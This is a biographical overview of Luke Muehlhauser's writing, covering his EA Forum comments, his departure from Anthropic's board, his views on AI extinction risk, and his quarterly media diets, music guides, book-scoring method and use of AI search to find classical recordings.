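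In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, wrote that much of the time his behaviour shows he doesn't want to help strangers, animals or future people. He added that he thinks he "wants to want to" help them, and that he sometimes acts on that wish.

A commenter found a factual problem in the essay after Aryeh shared it on the forum in *Luke Muehlhauser: Effective Altruism As I See It*. The commenter said its point about farm animal welfare could not be right, because many other charities and businesses worked in the field and surely dominated it. The commenter quoted a talk in which Leah Edgerton of Animal Charity Evaluators said that three funders and advisers linked to effective altruism had influenced about $40 million of funding for farmed animal advocacy in 2018, a share the commenter put at 25%. Muehlhauser looked into it and changed the essay's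 final paragraph and its footnote.

### Leaving Anthropic's board

Muehlhauser sat on the board of the AI company Anthropic while he was funding AI governance work at Open Philanthropy. He resigned from the board on 28 May 2024. On 12 June he explained on the blog that combining the seat with his grantmaking had become increasingly difficult, and that he had not left over safety concerns.

Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors* mentions in one sentence that Muehlhauser decided to step down "to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy". This is compatible with his own account but vaguer, since it could simply mean that he was short of time.

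Some people on LessWrong were unconvinced. One sceptic couldn't see why a director shouldn't also support strong regulation, and thought that if Anthropic believed this looked bad, something might be very wrong there. Another wrote that Open Philanthropy funded very little applied policy work, and that most of what it did fund was work Anthropic supported anyway, such as research on testing AI models. This commenter also saw no sign that Open Philanthropy was changing its approach after Muehlhauser left Anthropic's board. Others thought he had given up the more important of his two jobs, because Open Philanthropy could have replaced him with someone who had similar beliefs.

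A LessWrong user also worked out who controlled each board seat. Anthropic had set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose some of its directors, and the trust was due to take control of Muehlhauser's seat that July. So he may have given up only a month or two on the board, unless the trust would have kept him. The trust chose Kreps for a different seat.

Muehlhauser's explanation is still believable. He wrote on the forum around the end of 2024, again as lukeprog, that some organisations prefer funders without ties to particular AI companies, and a seat on Anthropic's board was such a tie. Karnofsky, who had a related problem, says in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that he is leaving Open Philanthropy partly to remove confusion about his role in its funding decisions, especially since he is married to the president of a major AI company.

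But the blog post shows only the reason Muehlhauser gave, not whether he was happy with Anthropic's safety work. In the same forum note he wrote that frontier AI companies "are creating enormous risks to humanity" and that their safety and security precautions were inadequate, and he made no exception for Anthropic. Someone could believe this and stay on the board to improve matters, or leave for an unrelated reason, so outsiders can't tell how much this belief influenced him.

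### Where the writing on AI went

Before 2015, Muehlhauser's professional writing on AI appeared mostly through MIRI and LessWrong. The Goertzel dialogue was part of a series of interviews. MIRI's blog also announced his more academic work, including a paper with Bill Hibbard in *Communications of the ACM*, a widely read computer science journal (MIRI, 2014).

While at Open Philanthropy, he wrote pieces for its website, including a list of 12 "tentative" ideas for US AI policy. When someone on the forum asked whether Open Philanthropy worked with people who disagreed with its policy views, he said that it did and that he really meant the word "tentative".

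He used the Effective Altruism Forum to reach readers who already knew the subject, and in 2021 he posted "A personal take on longtermist AI governance" there. Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-run future should be a priority. His forum profile lists 238 comments, while his blog has become mostly quarterly lists. A forum suits arguments about strategy because people who disagree are already there and can reply.

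One of these comments contains his clearest statement about extinction. He wrote it between November 2024 and July 2025, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI was still a draft. Yudkowsky had been telling people that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, and had suggested that effective altruists used milder words largely to sound respectable. Muehlhauser replied that since 2010 his "inside view", the conclusion he drew from his own reasoning alone, had been that under anything close to current conditions, probably everyone would die or be severely disempowered. When he also considered other people's opinions and comparable cases, he was more agnostic and did not always reach "probably".

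He thought the real difference between them was how confident anyone can be about poorly understood technologies in poorly understood circumstances. Forecasts made with the method he recommends give some support to his caution. In 2022, superforecasters and AI researchers put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at around 0.4% to 3%, far below his inside view. But later research found no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on near-term questions and their long-term forecasts, so a good record of forecasting elections and border clashes gives little reason to trust the low figure either.

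Muehlhauser encouraged people who agreed with Yudkowsky to argue "loudly and repeatedly", because he saw a lack of political will as the main obstacle to reducing the risk. He also said that most concrete progress, such as export controls on chips and AI companies' safety policies, had come from dozens of people working mostly behind the scenes. A forum user called Habryka guessed, without much confidence, that these efforts had done more harm than good, partly because people working behind the scenes often couldn't be open about their motives. Another user thought the social pressure in effective altruism was the opposite of what Yudkowsky described, and that people who privately considered the risk nonsense were too polite to say so.

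### The personal-views notice

In his comment on Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser says that he is giving his personal view and that Open Philanthropy has no single view on the matter. His Industrial Revolution study has a similar note. Such notes are common among his colleagues. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith says that he showed the post to the communications staff of both organisations but speaks only for himself.

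A grantmaker needs this kind of notice more than most writers do, because people seeking grants will read his opinions as hints about what he will fund. Someone who sees him praise a policy might design a project around it, and someone who disagrees with him might not apply. The notice makes clear that the opinions on his blog are not funding rules. In his forum note, Muehlhauser says that Open Philanthropy has funded hundreds of people who disagree with it in major ways, including about whether AI could cause a global catastrophe.

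In that note, Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy regularly recommended right-of-centre AI policy projects to "several funders". One reader immediately asked whether it meant anything that he hadn't named Good Ventures, the organisation's largest funding partner. Muehlhauser confirmed that it did, because Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some projects of this kind, though he said the boundaries were fuzzy and the real shortage was of good projects. Habryka complained about an earlier comment of Muehlhauser's, which he was confident most readers had taken to mean that Good Ventures had no substantial objection to such grants.

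Muehlhauser doesn't use the notice consistently. The superforecasting post doesn't have it, even though he recommends three forecasting suppliers to other organisations there and Open Philanthropy had been a customer of all three. He does disclose the work Open Philanthropy commissioned from them, which probably helps readers more than a general disclaimer would have.

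## Lists of music, books and films

Most of Muehlhauser's posts since late 2021 record what he listened to, watched and read, mainly in quarterly "media diets". He was writing these by 1 October 2021 and had probably started earlier, since that day's post links to playlists for "past quarters and years".

### The media diets

*Media diet for Q4 2025* (Muehlhauser, 2025) shows the typical format. Music comes first and takes up most of the post. Muehlhauser lists the music he "most enjoyed discovering" that quarter, however old it is. He then lists the films and television he "really liked", with a star for those he "loved", followed by every game he finished or gave up on (none that quarter) and stand-up comedy. He posts his book ratings on Goodreads, a book review site.

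Unlike a review, a typical entry gives only an artist, a title and a year, without describing the music or saying why Muehlhauser likes it. But he does specify which parts of a work he liked, often down to single movements of a concerto, and he lists only music he enjoys. In early 2024, he found the vocals on Will Ramos's "To the Hellfire" very impressive ("How many different species of demon do you hear?"), but he left the song off his list because he couldn't quite say he enjoyed it.

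For the first quarter of 2025, Muehlhauser listed ten artists, among them the band Pinkshinyultrablast and the composer Bryce Dessner. The works date from 1993 to 2023, so none was a new release.

He also explored classical pieces that someone other than the composer had arranged for acoustic guitar. He lists his favourites in twenty entries, one for each performer or group. They include Johan Smith's version of Schubert's "Erlkönig" and the Los Angeles Guitar Quartet's version of Tchaikovsky's *The Nutcracker Suite*. He had done something similar with orchestral arrangements in *Media diet for Q3 2023* (Muehlhauser, 2023), and says he listened to hundreds of them.

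The guitar survey and its playlist are a handy starting point for anyone who likes the instrument, but less useful for choosing between versions. Three of the guitarists play the same Bach prelude, the first movement of BWV 1006, and Muehlhauser doesn't compare them. Eight of the twenty entries include Bach, which could mean that his music suits the guitar or only that guitarists arrange a lot of it. To tell which, a reader would need to know which arrangements Muehlhauser heard and rejected.

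By the end of 2025 Muehlhauser was also recording the composers he had tried without finding a piece he strongly liked. He had listened to a significant portion of the recorded music of several hundred composers. Of those he calls new to him, about 110 had written at least one piece he strongly liked, and about 250 had not. Including the second group makes the list much more informative, because a reader can see that Zoltán Kodály is missing from the favourites even though Muehlhauser tried him. But 360 composers in three months is about four a day, so many of his judgements must be first impressions.

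Muehlhauser named Yoko Kanno's *Cowboy Bebop* among his favourite discoveries of late 2021, and Alex Shapiro's "Moment" among those of early 2024. But in his post from the end of 2025, he listed both composers as new to him and said he strongly liked nothing by either. He may have forgotten the earlier pieces, or no longer liked them as much.

The film lists are more consistent. *Favorite Movies Since 2009* is a permanent page of the films Muehlhauser "loved", arranged by year. The two 2025 films with a star in that quarter's media diet, *Weapons* and *Splitsville*, are on it, and the ones he only "really liked" are not. He says the page lists the films he most enjoyed, not necessarily the best. He marks films with an asterisk when he is less sure other people will enjoy them, including three of the four Yorgos Lanthimos films on the page.

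Muehlhauser marks a year "unfinished" if he has seen fewer than 70% of the films that look like possible favourites. Without that label, the page's 21 films for 2013 and three for 2024 could suggest that films had got worse. He listed three music discoveries in the first quarter of 2023 and more than eighty a year later, probably because he was exploring more. Over several years the lists give a detailed picture of his taste, but they are weak evidence about the quality of the music or films because he rarely gives reasons that someone with different taste could weigh.

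### Guides for new listeners

The two standing music guides are for beginners. In *A beginner's guide to modern art jazz*, Muehlhauser uses "art jazz" for jazz that tries to express new musical ideas instead of preserving old styles or reworking standards. The best existing guide he knew was by the critic Piero Scaruffi, who complained that most histories of jazz devote 80 to 90% of their pages to the years before the 1960s. Muehlhauser also concentrates on the later period, but includes only albums that many new listeners might enjoy.

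Muehlhauser begins with short samples of jazz up to about 1960, then lists the most-played art jazz from 1959 to 1970, with Miles Davis's *Kind of Blue* at the top. He admits that play counts are an imperfect measure of accessibility, because people often play music that others have told them is good. He says anyone who likes the bebop, cool jazz or hard bop in these samples will probably like nearly all the well-reviewed albums in those styles, so he refers them to ratings sites.

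Post-bop, the looser music that grew out of bebop and hard bop, varies too much for that advice to work, so from there on he makes his own lists, by style and then by artist. Unlike most jazz fans, he thinks mainly about composers rather than performers. He leaves out many famous albums that consist mostly of covers, and puts Paul Bley's *Closer* under Carla Bley, who wrote most of it.

Muehlhauser also explains some genre terms for newcomers. Free jazz may do without planned chords, tempos or melodies, and he warns that much of it sounds like "random screeching noises to most people". "Third stream" is the composer Gunther Schuller's 1957 term for music about halfway between jazz and classical. Schuller insisted on improvisation, but Muehlhauser is less strict and adds an asterisk to the name to mark his changed definition.

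Muehlhauser tells readers to start with the albums in bold. He felt his methods for judging the best jazz were still developing, so he put in bold whatever appeared on Scaruffi's ranked lists for each decade and, after 1999, Scaruffi's top album of each year. He therefore chose the accessible albums himself and relied on Scaruffi to identify the outstanding ones among them. This approach is sensible, but an album that Scaruffi ranks highly isn't necessarily the easiest one to begin with.

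The guide is also very long for beginners, with more than a hundred artists under post-bop alone. The links to recordings help, since a reader can listen for a minute and move on. In January 2018 Muehlhauser stopped adding to the page for lack of time and began putting newer finds in a separate document.

The companion guide covers modern classical music. A user of CleverLibre Social, a social network, recommended it for its "more approachable composers" and its film soundtracks. Users of the community site MetaFilter discussed it at greater length in a 2020 thread, *The best way to say "hello" to modern classical music*. Judging by the comments, Muehlhauser starts at about 1970, presents the music in a series of numbered "attempts", and includes film scores and avant-garde rock alongside concert works.

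Most of the commenters loved it. One, who was teaching music history at the time, called it "a terrific essay and set of lists" but objected to some of the style names, such as "holy minimalism". Another pointed out that starting at 1970 makes the job easier, because composers had begun to write more listenable music again, which is also a good reason for beginners to start there.

The music teacher also disagreed with Muehlhauser about how people come to enjoy difficult music. The teacher thought most listeners know only songs, with their verses and choruses, so a long piece that develops its ideas sounds aimless to them. The teacher had once found Brahms boring for this reason, and had often changed how people heard a piece by pointing out its structure. Another commenter had learned to love Beethoven's late quartets by first listening to all of Haydn's in order. Muehlhauser suspects that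 very few people can follow most musical development, and he looks for music they can enjoy without following it. The teacher's approach takes more effort from a beginner but might let them enjoy far more music.

A third commenter listed works missing from the guide, including Elena Kats-Chernin's second piano concerto. Nearly six years later, Muehlhauser named that concerto among his favourites and said the composer was new to him.

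### Scoring books

Muehlhauser went back to reading fiction in late 2023, after more than 15 years without it. By the end of 2024 he had finished 151 works, 143 of them that year, and abandoned another 80. He rates the works he finishes from one to five stars, based only on how much he enjoyed them, and gave 13 of them five stars.

In a post on 31 December 2024, he used these ratings to work out his favourite authors. An author gets one point for each page of a 4.5-star work and two for each page of a 5-star work.

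| Author | Works counted | Five-star works | Points | Points per work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Abercrombie | 6 | 5 | 5,637 | 940 |
| Ken Follett | 2 | 2 | 4,426 | 2,213 |
| Larry McMurtry | 2 | 1 | 2,467 | 1,234 |
| Brandon Sanderson | 2 | 0 | 2,095 | 1,048 |

This rule strongly favours long books. Follett's *World Without End* has 1,237 pages and earns 2,474 points, more than McMurtry's total. Ken Liu's 32-page story *The Paper Menagerie* also got five stars but earns 64. Sanderson comes fourth without any five-star works, while Andy Weir, who wrote Muehlhauser's favourite novel, *Project Hail Mary*, isn't on the list. At two points a page, that novel would need 1,048 pages to overtake Sanderson, and it is less than half that long.

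If each work earned one or two points regardless of length, Abercrombie would have 11 and would almost certainly still be first. Sanderson's place does depend on page counts, because without them he would have two points and could at best tie with Weir.

Muehlhauser finds it strange to count books without mentioning their length, when the shortest "book" he read in 2024 had three pages and the longest had 2,184. Counting pages makes some sense, because a long novel he loves gives him many more hours of pleasure than a short story, and the score roughly measures that total. He seems to think about music in the same way, since he announces when a composer has "crossed the 5-hour mark" as one of his favourites. However, the score subtracts nothing for books he disliked or abandoned, so an author he enjoys only now and then could still rank highly by writing enough.

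Muehlhauser judges artistic merit separately from enjoyment. His list of the "best" five-star works begins with *Lonesome Dove*, *Stoner*, *Of Mice and Men* and *The Heroes*, and doesn't include *Project Hail Mary*. He says that *Lolita* and *The Grapes of Wrath*, among others, might be just as good, but he didn't enjoy them enough to give them five stars.

Muehlhauser expects all these lists to change a lot. *Project Hail Mary* was only the fifth novel he read as an adult, and he wonders whether he was easier to impress then. He had not yet tried Shakespeare, the Brontës or Tolkien as an adult. His list of books to read has more than 3,800 entries, which would take him over 26 years to read at his 2024 pace.

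### Finding a recording

Classical music is much harder to look up than novels or films. In *The classical music world is actively hostile to listeners* (Muehlhauser, 2025), posted on 21 September, he complains that critics recommend pieces for their historical importance and that a single piece can have many names. Beethoven's "Moonlight Sonata" is also called "Piano Sonata No. 14 in C-sharp minor" and "Mondscheinsonate". Streaming services built around pop music often fail to find a piece even when they have it.

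Muehlhauser says that most works by most composers outside the 350 or so most popular have no recording. For comparison, he cites Kings of Leon, the 350th most popular or acclaimed rock act on one list, and asks readers to imagine that most of the band's songs existed only as sheet music and in occasional concerts.

He concedes that the comparison is unfair because there have been far more rock acts than classical composers. He used Google's Gemini to estimate that there have been 50,000 to 75,000 composers and 2 to 8 million rock acts. On those figures, the rock equivalent of the 350th composer would rank between about 9,000th and 56,000th, and few people would know the band. His point may well hold, since even obscure bands usually release their songs, but using Kings of Leon as the comparison exaggerates the gap.

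He had already described a solution to the search problem in *Find classical music on Spotify with AI* (Muehlhauser, 2025), posted on 18 May. He was looking for an oboe concerto in A major by Georg Philipp Telemann, but Spotify's top results included a Telemann concerto in E minor and a Vivaldi concerto. Searching for the work's catalogue number, TWV 51:A2, brought up other Telemann pieces. He then asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, for links to any Spotify recordings of TWV 51:A2, and it found three.

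Asking Perplexity for Spotify links takes more typing and clicks than a working search box would, Muehlhauser says, but in his experience it is much better than Spotify at finding classical recordings on Spotify. He gives only one example and guesses that other AI systems with web search may do as well. Asking for links was important because AI systems sometimes invent things, and a link to a recording takes seconds to check. His readers cannot check Gemini's count of the world's rock bands as easily.
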